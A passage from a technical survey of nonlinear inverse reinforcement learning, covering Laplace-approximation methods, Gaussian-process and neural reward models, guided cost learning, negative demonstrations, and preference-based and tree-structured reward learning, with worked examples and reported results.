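−(k/2)(u − m)² + ½ log k − ½ log 2π.

If two demonstrations lie 0.2 metres from m, one on each side, the best k is 1/0.04, or 25. If they lie twice as far away, the best k is 6.25. The learned curvature therefore reflects how precisely the expert acted. The formula is exact in this example because the reward is quadratic.

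The log determinant can be undefined at the start of training if the initial weights are poorly chosen, because the reward may curve upward at a demonstration. A bell-shaped reward, for example, curves downward only near its peak and upward farther out. In the version with linear rewards, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature with zero gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity matrix, and double its weight until the reward curves downward at every demonstration. They then drive the weight to zero through a series of optimizations with gradually adjusted penalties, since removing it too quickly makes the computation unstable.

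### Derivatives along a path

An early action affects the reward of many later steps. Let A_t be the derivative of x_t with respect to the previous state, and B_t its derivative with respect to the action u_t. By the chain rule, the effect of action s on state t is

- ∂x_t/∂u_s = B_s when t = s,
- ∂x_t/∂u_s = A_t · ∂x_{t−1}/∂u_s when t > s,

and zero when t < s, because an action cannot change the past. These derivatives make up the state-action Jacobian. Levine and Koltun published an erratum stating that the paper's equation for this matrix has incorrect indices, so anyone implementing the method should not copy the printed version.

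Let J be the transpose of this Jacobian, and use subscripts on r for its derivatives with respect to actions and states. Then

g = r_u + J r_x,

H = r_uu + J r_xx Jᵀ + (∂²x/∂u²) r_x.

Solving for H⁻¹g directly takes time cubic in both the path length and the number of action dimensions, so doubling the path length multiplies the work by eight. Levine and Koltun speed this up by dropping the last term of H, which amounts to treating the dynamics as linear near the path. Each step's reward depends only on that step's state and action, so the remaining matrices have a regular structure that lets a program process the path one step at a time. Doubling the path length then only doubles the work. In their tests, this approximation gave results similar to the full calculation.

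Park and Levine give one version of the fast calculation in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*. It works backward from the last step, approximating Q and V as quadratics at each step, and adds up the log probabilities of the demonstrated actions. This is the soft Bellman recursion again, with one quadratic function per time step instead of a table of all states.

### The Gaussian process variant

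The approximation works with any reward that has first and second derivatives. In the linear variant, the derivatives of the reward are weighted sums of the derivatives of the features. The nonlinear variant uses GPIRL's reward model, in which a kernel spreads the rewards learned at a few inducing points to all other feature values. Calling the inducing rewards y, since u now stands for actions, the reward at step t is

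r(x_t, u_t) = k_t K⁻¹y + θ·f_t.

The vector k_t holds the covariances between the features at step t and the inducing points, and K holds the covariances among the inducing points. The last term is an optional weighted sum of further features f_t.

Only k_t changes when the path moves slightly, so the derivatives of the GP part come from the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, the derivative of k with respect to feature j is −λⱼ(fⱼ − fⱼ′)k, where fⱼ′ is the feature's value at the inducing point. The program multiplies this by the feature's derivative with respect to the state and sums the products over all features. For example, with one feature, λ = 4, β = 1, an inducing point at 1 and a path that passes through 0.8, the kernel's slope is 0.74. If turning a joint by one radian changes the feature at a rate of 0.5, the covariance rises at a rate of 0.37 per radian. The second derivative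 has two parts, one from the curvature of the kernel and one from the curvature of the features.

Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Take inducing points from the feature vectors on the demonstrated paths.
2. Choose starting values for y, the kernel settings λ and β, and the weights θ.
3. Compute the reward's first and second derivatives at every step of every demonstration.
4. Compute the approximate log likelihood of the demonstrations, and add GPIRL's terms for the probability of y and the kernel settings.
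5. Improve all the parameters together with L-BFGS, and repeat from step 3.

GPIRL also adds random states to its inducing points, whereas this method concentrates on the regions the expert visited. The time to invert K still grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, but the linear variant avoids this.

### Why the features must be smooth

Levine and Koltun require features that are differentiable with respect to states and actions. The program can estimate the derivatives numerically and needs to do so only once, before training. But discontinuous features are poorly suited to the method.

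This excludes the trees of MMPBoost and LEARCH and the conjunctions of FIRL and BNP-FIRL, at least in their original form. Their outputs change only at thresholds, so their derivatives are undefined there and zero everywhere else. If a reward consists of a tree plus a penalty on large actions, the penalty alone determines g and H. The likelihood is then the same whatever values the tree assigns, so the tree cannot be learned from the demonstrations. Replacing each threshold with a smooth S-curve, as in GPIRL's warped kernel, would make the outputs differentiable, but the derivatives would be close to zero except near the threshold.

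The dynamics must also be smooth. A foot striking the ground changes the motion abruptly, so Park and Levine used a simulator with softened contacts to reproduce running.

### Navigation and robot arms

Levine and Koltun first tested the method on two simulated tasks with known rewards. In one, an agent takes continuous steps on a plane, and in the other, it controls the joint torques of a robot arm that moves in a plane. The true reward has a peak in the center surrounded by four pits, and a penalty for large actions. The standard features were a grid of 25 evenly spaced bell curves and the squared size of the action. These features suit a linear method well because the true reward is close to a weighted sum of them.

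Levine and Koltun compared both variants with linear MaxEnt on a discretized version of each task and with OptV, a 2010 method by Dvijotham and Todorov. OptV avoids repeated planning by learning a value function directly, but it needs features that describe long-term value, which are hard to design and do not carry over to other problems. To score a learned reward, they planned globally optimal paths for it from 32 new starting states and measured how much less true reward these paths earned than the best possible ones.

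The navigation test used 4 to 64 examples, either globally optimal or only locally optimal. A program produced the locally optimal ones by improving a random sequence of actions until no small change helped, so the path could end up on the wrong side of a pit. Both variants converged to the correct policy with either kind of example, and the linear one needed fewer. MaxEnt did not converge to the correct policy with locally optimal examples, however many it received. OptV generalized poorly to parts of the plane the examples had not covered.

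The GP was useful in a test on a two-joint arm, where the learner received either the grid of bell curves or only the coordinates of the arm's tip. A weighted sum of two coordinates can only describe a tilted plane, which has no peak or pits, so only the GP variant learned the reward from the coordinates. The GP made up for the missing features, but when a designer had already supplied good ones, it only increased the number of examples needed.

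Levine and Koltun also tested both variants on arms with more joints, increasing the number from two to eight, which gives 16 state variables. They report that the quality of the learned reward did not decline appreciably and that processing time rose gradually. OptV's processing time grew exponentially, and MaxEnt was intractable beyond two joints.

These tests used new starting states but kept the peak and the pits in the same place. A GP over the coordinates of the arm's tip is in effect a map of one workspace and would be wrong if the peak moved. The results show that the method scales and can learn a nonlinear reward, but they are not transfer tests like those in objectworld.

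Park and Levine came closer to testing transfer, though they used the linear variant. They learned a reward for a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom from motion-capture data of a person running on flat ground. They then used it to plan runs on rough terrain and after a sideways push of 5,000 newtons lasting a tenth of a second. After the push, the humanoid took a large sideways step to avoid falling, whereas a controller that tracked the recorded motion slid sideways using implausibly large torques. On rough terrain, both methods did reasonably well. Park and Levine present these results as pictures and call them preliminary. The features took considerable design work, including separate targets for the feet in each quarter of the stride.

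### Three driving styles

To test the method on human demonstrations, Levine and Koltun built a driving simulator with gas, brakes and steering as the actions. They used the GP variant and sixteen 13-second examples to learn three driving styles: aggressive (cutting off other cars), evasive (driving fast but keeping clear of them) and tailgating. The features were speed, distance from the lane center, and bell curves covering the areas in front of, behind and beside other cars.

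They had no true reward to score against, so they compared the learned driving with held-out human drives from the same starting states. The last two columns give the time spent within two car lengths behind or in front of another car.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time behind (s) | Time in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
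| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are clearly distinct, and the learned aggressive driver is very close to the human one. But the learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the person, and the learned evasive driver spends 60% more time close behind other cars. Levine and Koltun did not report results for the linear variant on this task, so the experiment doesn't show that driving needed a GP. The features already marked the areas around other cars, and a weighted sum of them might have done as well.

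### What a local method cannot learn

The Laplace approximation discards the information in an expert's choice between two very different routes. Suppose an obstacle can be passed on either side. Each side has one best route, the reward peaks equally sharply around both, and the total reward is 2 higher on the right. The full MaxEnt model gives the right side a probability of 0.88 and the left side 0.12, so a demonstration on the right is evidence that the right side is better. The approximation computes each route's likelihood as if the other did not exist, so the same demonstration gives no evidence about which side is better.

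The local method has an advantage if the expert went left out of habit. The full model would treat the choice as evidence that the left side has higher reward, distorting the reward it learns, while the local method would learn only from how the expert drove once there. Arenz notes that assuming global optimality adds constraints on the reward, which help only if the assumption is true and otherwise mislead. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method does not use global optimality even when the demonstrations are globally optimal.

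The learned reward still ranks the two routes, but the ranking comes from the features and the kernel. This was enough in the navigation task, probably because the examples crossed much of the plane and their local slopes determined the shape of the reward surface. It may not be enough when the important choices are between separate alternatives. LEARCH could learn from such choices, such as which side of a forest a person took, because its planner also generated a route on the other side for comparison.

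*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from real traffic. It compares the Laplace method with one that approximates the MaxEnt integral using a fixed set of sampled trajectories. Both methods learned linear rewards from the same features. In one task, cars crossed a roundabout freely, with 80 trajectories for training and 33 for testing. In the other, a car merged in front of or behind another, with 150 pairs for training and 83 for testing. The errors below are average distances between predicted and actual trajectories.

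| Task | Method | Error, same location (m) | Error, new location (m) | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving | Laplace | 0.23 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Free driving | Sampling | 0.21 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Merging | Laplace | 0.14 | 0.16 | 90 |
| Merging | Sampling | 0.066 | 0.072 | 5 |

In free driving, the two methods were about equally accurate at the training location. In merging, the Laplace method's error was twice as large as the sampling method's. A merging driver can yield or go first, and the sampler generates trajectories for both options, so the larger error is consistent with the Laplace method missing such alternatives because it is local. But Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and they ran the Laplace method themselves. They also found that training with the Laplace method was sensitive to noisy data and poorly chosen features, mainly because of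 numerical problems with the Hessian. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, also question the Laplace approximation's accuracy for complex costs and use sampling instead. Later researchers used sampling to train neural network costs as well.

A local approach can also have trouble after learning, because a trajectory optimizer needs a starting path on a new map, and a poor one can leave it on the wrong side of an obstacle even if the learned cost is correct. *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (2015) addressed this problem for robot arms with seven joints. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues learned a linear cost on a graph of 210,000 random arm positions, where summing over paths is feasible, and then smoothed the best paths with a local optimizer. They had about 50 demonstrations per task and held out 30% of them for testing.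 In a task that required carrying a cup without passing over a laptop, the arm was above electronic objects for 1.2% of the trajectory, compared with 2.1% for the human demonstrators. When the optimizer started from random paths instead of paths from the graph, the arm's figure rose to 3.1%.

Byravan and colleagues also tried learning the cost with the local optimizer alone, but training failed to converge. They expected similar problems with Levine and Koltun's method but did not run it. Their local-optimizer version compared the features of optimized and demonstrated paths, as MMP does, instead of using the Laplace likelihood. It also used about 100 yes-or-no features, which Levine and Koltun's method could not have used without smoothing.

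## Comparison with neural networks and deep Gaussian processes (2015–2016)

A GP gives similar rewards to states with similar features, so someone still has to choose features that make this reasonable. In 2015, two groups proposed models that learn such features together with the reward. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner replaced the GP with a neural network in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Jin, Damianou and colleagues stacked one GP on top of another in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*. Both groups kept the MaxEnt model of the expert and compared their models mainly with GPIRL.

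### A network in the MaxEnt likelihood

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, here max(0, z). The input is a state's feature vector and the final output is that state's reward. A network with no hidden layers is a weighted sum of features, so linear MaxEnt is a special case.

To train the network, the program needs to know how the log likelihood of the demonstrations changes with each weight. It first finds how the likelihood changes with each state's reward. When moves are deterministic and there is no discount, the log likelihood of a demonstrated path is its total reward minus V at the start. Raising the reward of state s by a small amount raises the total by that amount times the number of times the path visits s. It also raises V by that amount times the number of visits the model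 expects. The derivative is therefore

demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s.

If the demonstrations cross a cell 8 times and the model expects 5.5 crossings, the difference is +2.5, so the cell's reward should rise. The chain rule multiplies each state's difference by the derivative of its reward with respect to a weight and sums the products over all states. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes these sums for all the weights in one backward pass.

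Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on the features of every state to get the rewards.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the policy.
3. Start from the demonstrations' starting states, follow the policy through the transition model, and add up the expected visits to each state.
4. Subtract these from the demonstrated visits.
5. Backpropagate the differences and adjust the weights, with a small penalty on large weights.

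In the two-object example, an untrained model with equal rewards everywhere picks each option half the time. The difference is then +1/2 at the expert's two cells and −1/2 at the other two. In a linear reward, these differences cancel for both a and b, so training never changes the weights. Suppose a network also has a hidden unit max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only near both objects. The derivative for the weight on its output is +1/2, so that weight rises. After two steps of size 1 on the output weights alone, the reward is 0.76 near both objects, −0.12 near object 1 only and 0 in the other two cells, which is the true order.

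I gave the network the right hidden unit in this example.

Real training starts from random weights, and the same differences also adjust the hidden units. The likelihood is not concave in the weights, so the search can end in a local optimum.

LEARCH, the boosting method of Ratliff and colleagues, uses the same kind of difference, but each round fits a new function to it and adds that function to the old ones. The network instead changes the weights it already has. If d(s) is the difference at state s and ∇g(s) is the gradient of that state's reward with respect to the weights, a step of size α changes the reward at any state x by approximately

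α Σ d(s) ∇g(x)·∇g(s),

summed over all states s. The inner product determines how far a correction at one state spreads to another, as the kernel does in GPIRL. But GPIRL's kernel has only a few adjustable settings, whereas this inner product changes with every weight in the network.

### Objectworld and binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and drew demonstrations from an optimal policy in which 30% of the actions were random. They scored each method by expected value difference on the training map and on new random maps.

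On objectworld, with both continuous and discrete features, GPIRL learned a good reward from only a few demonstrations, while the network needed more to match it. With 64 demonstrations and two colors, both methods recovered the true reward much more accurately than linear MaxEnt. Both still performed well when the researchers added irrelevant colors, though the network overfitted slightly more. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that the need for more data will not matter for robots that collect data autonomously. That may be true of sensor readings, but a person still has to provide the demonstrations.

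The network needed fewer demonstrations on binaryworld, a benchmark the same researchers introduced. Each cell of the grid is randomly blue or red, and a state's nine binary features give the colors in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so it is hard to predict from any single cell's color.

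With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately. GPIRL got the reward right for some of the color patterns it had encountered but wrong for patterns it had not, and its reward was too smooth overall. BNP-FIRL also did poorly, which Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute to the number of conjunctions it would need. They put that number at 512, one for each pattern, but 252 would be enough because the other 260 patterns have zero reward. Even 252 is far more than its prior favors.

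### Why a smooth kernel fails on binaryworld

GPIRL's squared exponential kernel is stationary, so the covariance between two rewards depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. This covariance is always positive and shrinks as the difference grows. The rewards in binaryworld follow a different pattern. For any block with four blue cells, which has a reward of +1, the table lists how many blocks differ from it in a given number of cells. The last column gives the kernel's correlation when each feature has a relevance weight of 1, ignoring position noise.

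| Cells that differ | Number of blocks | With reward +1 | With reward −1 | Kernel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 84 | 0 | 40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 126 | 60 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.02 |

The kernel gives the nearest blocks the most influence on the predicted reward, but more than half of them have the opposite reward and none has the same one. Relevance weights can't correct this because all nine cells matter equally. The warped kernel doesn't help either, since warping a feature with two values only changes the distance between them. GPIRL can raise all the weights until the blocks are almost independent, but then it needs examples of nearly every pattern to learn its reward.

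A mathematical result on a similar problem suggests that the difficulty is general. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux studied the parity function, which is +1 if an even number of d bits are 1 and −1 otherwise. They proved that a weighted sum of equally wide bell curves centered on bit patterns needs at least 2^(d−1) curves to get every sign right, or 256 for nine bits. The theorem does not apply directly to Binaryworld, whose reward is not parity, but the reward has the same sign as parity wherever it is not zero, because four is even and five is odd. If the curves can be centered anywhere, d + 1 are enough, but GPIRL can center them only on bit patterns because it places its inducing points at the feature vectors of actual states.

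A network can first count the blue cells. If n is the count and [z]₊ stands for max(0, z), the reward is exactly

[n − 3]₊ − 3[n − 4]₊ + 3[n − 5]₊ − [n − 6]₊.

This takes four hidden units, each summing the nine features with equal weights. Training may not find this particular solution, but its small size helps explain how a network can predict the rewards of patterns that were not in its training data. Supplying the count as a feature would also make the problem easy for GPIRL, so binaryworld mainly tests whether a method can find the right feature.

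### The cost of using the learned reward

GPIRL computes the reward of a new state by comparing the state's features with every inducing point. With 128 points and nine features, this takes 1,152 squared differences, plus the exponentials. A network with two hidden layers of 20 units would need 600 multiplications, so the two methods require similar amounts of computation at this size. With one inducing point for each of binaryworld's 512 patterns, GPIRL would need 4,608 squared differences. Levine and colleagues included all the demonstrated states among their inducing points, so the number of points can also grow with the demonstrations. The computation for a network of fixed size doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it learned from.

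Training benefits less, because each step still requires solving the soft Bellman equations for the whole map, even though the network avoids inverting GPIRL's covariance matrix.

A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position on a grid, can also use information from a cell's surroundings. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer convolutional network only the objects or colors in each cell, without distances or neighborhood features. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with designed features. *Watch This* (2016) used the same gradient to train a network for path planning in cities, with sensor measurements as input.

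### Stacking Gaussian processes

Jin and colleagues also wanted to learn features, but thought that most deep models needed too much data for inverse reinforcement learning. In their model, a first layer of GPs turns each state's original features x into a few learned features z. A second GP, like the one in GPIRL, turns z into the reward. Each layer has its own inducing points:

z = k₁(x)K₁⁻¹v,  r = k₂(z)K₂⁻¹u.

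Here v holds the values of the learned features at the first layer's inducing points, and u holds the rewards at the second layer's. k₁(x) and k₂(z) are the covariances between a state and those points, and K₁ and K₂ are the covariances among the points.

For binaryworld, the first layer could learn approximately the number of blue cells, which is easy to represent because a GP with a wide kernel can approximate a weighted sum. The second kernel then only has to distinguish ten counts instead of 512 patterns. In plots of the learned features, states with the same reward form clear clusters, although they are mixed together in the original features.

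Ideally, the program would average over all possible learned features when computing the probability of the demonstrations. This integral has no closed form, partly because z appears inside the covariances of the second layer. Jin and colleagues therefore use a variational approximation, which replaces the exact distribution of the unknowns with a simpler one, q, and adjusts q to raise a lower bound on the log probability. They give v a normal distribution but treat u and z as single values. The objective is

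Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + log P(u) − KL(q(v) ‖ P(v)) − (τ/2) S − (nm/2) log(2π/τ).

The first two terms are the MaxEnt log likelihood and the GP prior on u, as in GPIRL. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, penalizes learned features that are improbable under the first layer's prior. S is the remaining variance of the m learned features, summed over all n states, so its term penalizes features that the inducing points leave uncertain. The model adds a little noise to the learned features, and τ is the inverse variance of that noise. Only the treatment of v is fully Bayesian. Strictly speaking, the expression is a penalized likelihood in u and z, because a distribution with no spread makes the usual lower bound infinitely low.

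The program optimizes all these quantities by gradient steps. On a new map, it computes z and then r from the two formulas above. With K inducing points per layer, the number of matrix operations grows as nK² instead of n³.

Jin and colleagues compared this method with GPIRL and several linear methods:

- On objectworld with continuous features, the deep GP had the lowest expected value difference on both training and new maps. Its advantage became clear as the number of demonstrations grew, so the result does not show that it needs very few.
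- On binaryworld, both GP methods did reasonably well on the training map, but the deep GP was significantly better on new ones. GPIRL had apparently learned the rewards of patterns it saw without learning the rule.
- On the police version of the highway task, the deep GP came closest to the optimal policy and, with 64 demonstrations, was the least likely to speed near police.

LEARCH did poorly on binaryworld, but Jin and colleagues list it among the linear methods, so the result does not show how well LEARCH works with trees. They also did not test the neural network, whose binaryworld results come from a separate experiment, so it is unclear whether the network or the deep GP needs fewer demonstrations.

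### Sampling for continuous control

All these methods require a model of the environment and a list of its states. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained neural costs for robot arms without either. Their MaxEnt model gives a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) the probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c(τ) is its total cost and Z is the integral of exp(−c) over all trajectories. Levine and Koltun had approximated Z around each demonstration. Finn and colleagues estimate it from M sampled trajectories and minimize

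(average cost of the demonstrations) + log (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q(τⱼ), the probability density of drawing sample j, corrects for the program drawing some trajectories more often than others. The gradient is again a difference between the demonstrations and the model's expectation, with a weighted average over samples replacing expected visits.

The estimate is poor if the samples miss the low-cost trajectories, but the program doesn't know where those are until it has learned the cost. Guided cost learning therefore improves the cost and the sampler together:

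1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller to collect a few trajectories, and add them to all the earlier samples.
3. Update the cost network by gradient steps on batches of demonstrations and samples.
4. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, using simple linear models of the robot's motion fitted to the latest trajectories.
5. Repeat from step 2.

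The program also adds demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Without them, the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations with no nearby sample to raise the estimate, and in practice the objective often became unbounded.

The simulated tasks used 20 to 40 demonstrations to train networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, so many different costs fit the data. Finn and colleagues found that penalizing large weights was often not enough, so they added two other penalties. The first, a smoothness penalty, applies to changes in the rate at which cost rises or falls along a trajectory. Costs of 5, 4, 3 and 2 at successive steps incur no penalty, while 5, 1, 4 and 2 incur 7² + 5² = 74. The second encourages the cost to fall throughout a demonstration, which suits tasks that end at a goal. The paper's text describes a strict decrease, but its printed formula penalizes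 only increases of more than 1. The smoothness penalty helped in all four settings they tested, and the second penalty helped in three. Without the smoothness penalty, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole.

They then tested the method on a real PR2 robot with 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task. "New controller" in the table means they kept the learned cost and trained a controller from scratch. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, uses a fixed sampling distribution.

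| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller learned with the cost | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish, neural | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds, neural | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring almonds, without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The pouring task needed a nonlinear cost, but the learned cost was hard to reuse. Finn and colleagues say it fits the demonstrations only locally, and they recommend rerunning the whole procedure for each new cup position and keeping the resulting controller. The dish cost transferred better, perhaps because its inputs gave the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so moving the slot changed little. For pouring, the network had to locate the cup using features learned from camera images. An attempt to learn the cost directly from pixels failed.

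### Neural rewards since 2016

Later methods often used the same loop, training a policy and a neural cost together. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) begins its account of deep inverse reinforcement learning with one such method, whose network learns to give demonstrations a lower cost than other trajectories. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also trains a policy against a network, but aims to match how often the expert visits each state-action pair.

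Costs inferred from demonstrations have also been used in self-driving cars. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an assessment that such costs have been very successful at predicting trajectories and guiding vehicles in unfamiliar environments. The assessment covers inferred costs in general, so it is not evidence that neural-network costs transfer better than others.

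Recent work has also fitted the MaxEnt model without requiring a particular kind of network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) trains any standard classifier to predict the expert's actions, then uses any standard regressor to estimate Q and the reward. Because many rewards fit the same behavior, the user has to add a condition that selects one, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state. The method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural method.

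Other neural reward models, such as the visual reward and progress models described in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), score task progress directly from observations instead of explaining the expert's behavior. They can therefore give a high score to a robot that completes the task differently from the demonstrator.

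## Other kinds of human data and newer feature methods (2016–2026)

Many nonlinear costs can fit the same few demonstrations, and guided cost learning needed extra penalties to choose among them. Since 2016, some researchers have tried to narrow the choice by collecting other kinds of data from people, such as examples of what to avoid or answers to questions. Others have tried restricting the cost to a few features that a person teaches or a program selects. Both approaches could reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn a nonlinear cost.

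### Demonstrations of what to avoid

A skilled driver rarely heads for the side of the road, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad it is to be there. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh extended GPIRL to learn from negative demonstrations as well.

Each demonstrator has a proficiency l between −1 and +1, where +1 is the expert and −1 is a demonstrator who maximizes the negative of the expert's reward. The method relates the rewards of two demonstrators by multiplying GPIRL's squared exponential kernel by cos(π|l − l′|/2). This factor is 1 for two experts and −1 for an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency −1.

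GPIRL's approximation makes the effect simple. The rewards at the inducing points belong to the expert, and every other reward follows directly from them, so a demonstrator with proficiency l has the reward

r_l = sin(πl/2) · r,

where r is the expert's reward. At a proficiency of 0.5, the demonstrator's rewards are 71% as large as the expert's, which makes mistakes more likely. At 0, the demonstrator acts at random. The program computes the MaxEnt likelihood of each demonstration under that demonstrator's own reward, and the rest of GPIRL's objective stays the same.

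In the two-object example, negative demonstrations would be no more informative than expert ones, because with two options and a single step, a fully negative demonstrator picks the worse option exactly as often as an expert picks the better one. Any benefit has to come from longer paths, where a negative demonstrator spends time in low-reward areas that an expert avoids.

Lee and colleagues tested this on objectworld with 128 binary features and the same reward as Choi and Kim. The table gives the expected value difference, averaged over eight runs.

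| Demonstrations | GPIRL, all positive | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Nine positive demonstrations and one negative one did about as well as 40 positive ones. The advantage of including negative demonstrations was gone by 640 demonstrations. The results are noisy. When half the demonstrations were negative, the score worsened from 0.17 with 40 demonstrations to 0.43 with 80.

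BNP-FIRL scored about 10 regardless of the number of demonstrations, although Choi and Kim had found it about as good as GPIRL under this reward. The settings may have differed, but the gap between the two results is large enough to cast doubt on how well the older methods were running. GPIRL is the fairest comparison because it differs from the new method only in not using negative data.

The negative demonstrators were programs that did the exact opposite of what the expert wanted. Human failures tend to mix good and bad behavior. For example, a driver who misses an exit has usually stayed in the lane, and a proficiency of −1 would count the lane-keeping as bad too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that failed demonstrations may contain desirable behavior, but they did not test failed demonstrations by humans. The method also requires someone to assign the proficiencies.

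### Questions instead of demonstrations

People can often say which of two trajectories they prefer even if they can't steer the robot well enough to demonstrate either. They may also want the robot to behave differently from how they do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the paper's method uses a GP to choose which trajectories to ask about.

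The method describes a whole trajectory by a short feature vector, such as its average speed and its smallest distance to another car, and models the reward as a function of that vector with a GP. To get the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another, it applies the curve that Qiao and Beling used for single actions to the difference between the two trajectories' rewards. After the person compares each pair, the program approximates the distribution over rewards with a new GP. This GP's variance accounts for the limited information in the answers, which the variance in GPIRL does not.

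The next question is the pair of trajectories that maximizes

(uncertainty about the answer) − (expected uncertainty if the reward were known).

Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits. The first term favors questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second rules out pairs the person would find hard to tell apart. Suppose the noise in the answers has variance 1, and the program predicts equal rewards for two trajectories. If the variance of the difference between their rewards is 0.1, they are probably almost equally good, and the answer provides about 0.04 bits. If the variance is 4, the person probably has a clear preference, and the answer provides about 0.54 bits.

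Ten people used the method to teach a robot a version of mini golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, which the robot did not know. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features. A linear reward always has its maximum at a corner of the allowed range, so it can't be highest for a target in the middle. Each method learned from 15 answers per person, and its predictions were then tested on five more random questions for each.

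| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Chosen by the program | 74% | 6.9 |
| GP | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Chosen by the program | 62% | 3.4 |

Both the nonlinear reward and the choice of questions helped, and the differences from the first row were statistically significant. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the GP eventually matched it.

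Fifteen answers are very few for a nonlinear reward, but this one had only two inputs. Bıyık and colleagues note that computation becomes heavy with many features and that somebody still has to design them. They did not compare questions with demonstrations. The targets also stayed in place, so a reward for speed and angle would be wrong as soon as a target moved. Because the reward is defined over a whole trajectory, a planner such as A*, which adds up costs step by step, can't use it directly.

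### Trees grown from preferences

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned a reward for each step from the same kind of comparison. Like FIRL, their method divides states and actions into groups with a regression tree and gives each group one reward:

1. Find a score for each trajectory so that the differences between scores match the person's answers as closely as possible.
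2. Divide each trajectory's score evenly among its steps.
3. Grow a tree whose splits reduce the variance of these step scores within the branches. The reward of a leaf is the average score of the steps in it.
4. Prune the tree to balance its accuracy in predicting the answers against its number of leaves.
5. Ask about more pairs, favoring trajectories whose scores are high or uncertain, and repeat.

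Unlike FIRL, the program finds its own thresholds by trying every value in the labeled trajectories, and an inconsistent answer only makes the fit worse.

Each of the four simulated tasks used 600 to 620 answers, about an hour of a person's time. When a program answered using the true reward, agents trained on the learned rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. With answers from 62 people, the method worked for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed in a maze and in driving a car to a goal.

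Step 2 helps explain the failures. If a ten-step trajectory earns a score of 10 only because of its last step, the method still gives each step a score of 1. Only trajectories that share the early steps but miss the last one can correct this, but in the maze most trajectories that got close to the goal went on to reach it. The learned reward therefore covered the whole upper third of the maze, and agents stopped short of the goal.

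In the driving task, the car always started facing right, so the successful trajectories mostly went straight ahead. The tree learned to penalize leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line. Bewley and Lecue found this mistake by reading the tree, which would have been much harder with a neural network. Avoiding it would have required more balanced data.

In another experiment, a person compared trajectories while the agent was still learning. At first the program fixed the reward after 100 trajectories, and the agent then exploited the reward's errors. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training solved this in both tasks tested.

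### Teaching one feature at a time

A demonstration combines information about which features matter and how to trade them off. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, a method for robot arms that collects the two separately. A person teaches a missing feature by guiding the arm along a path, called a feature trace, from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away.

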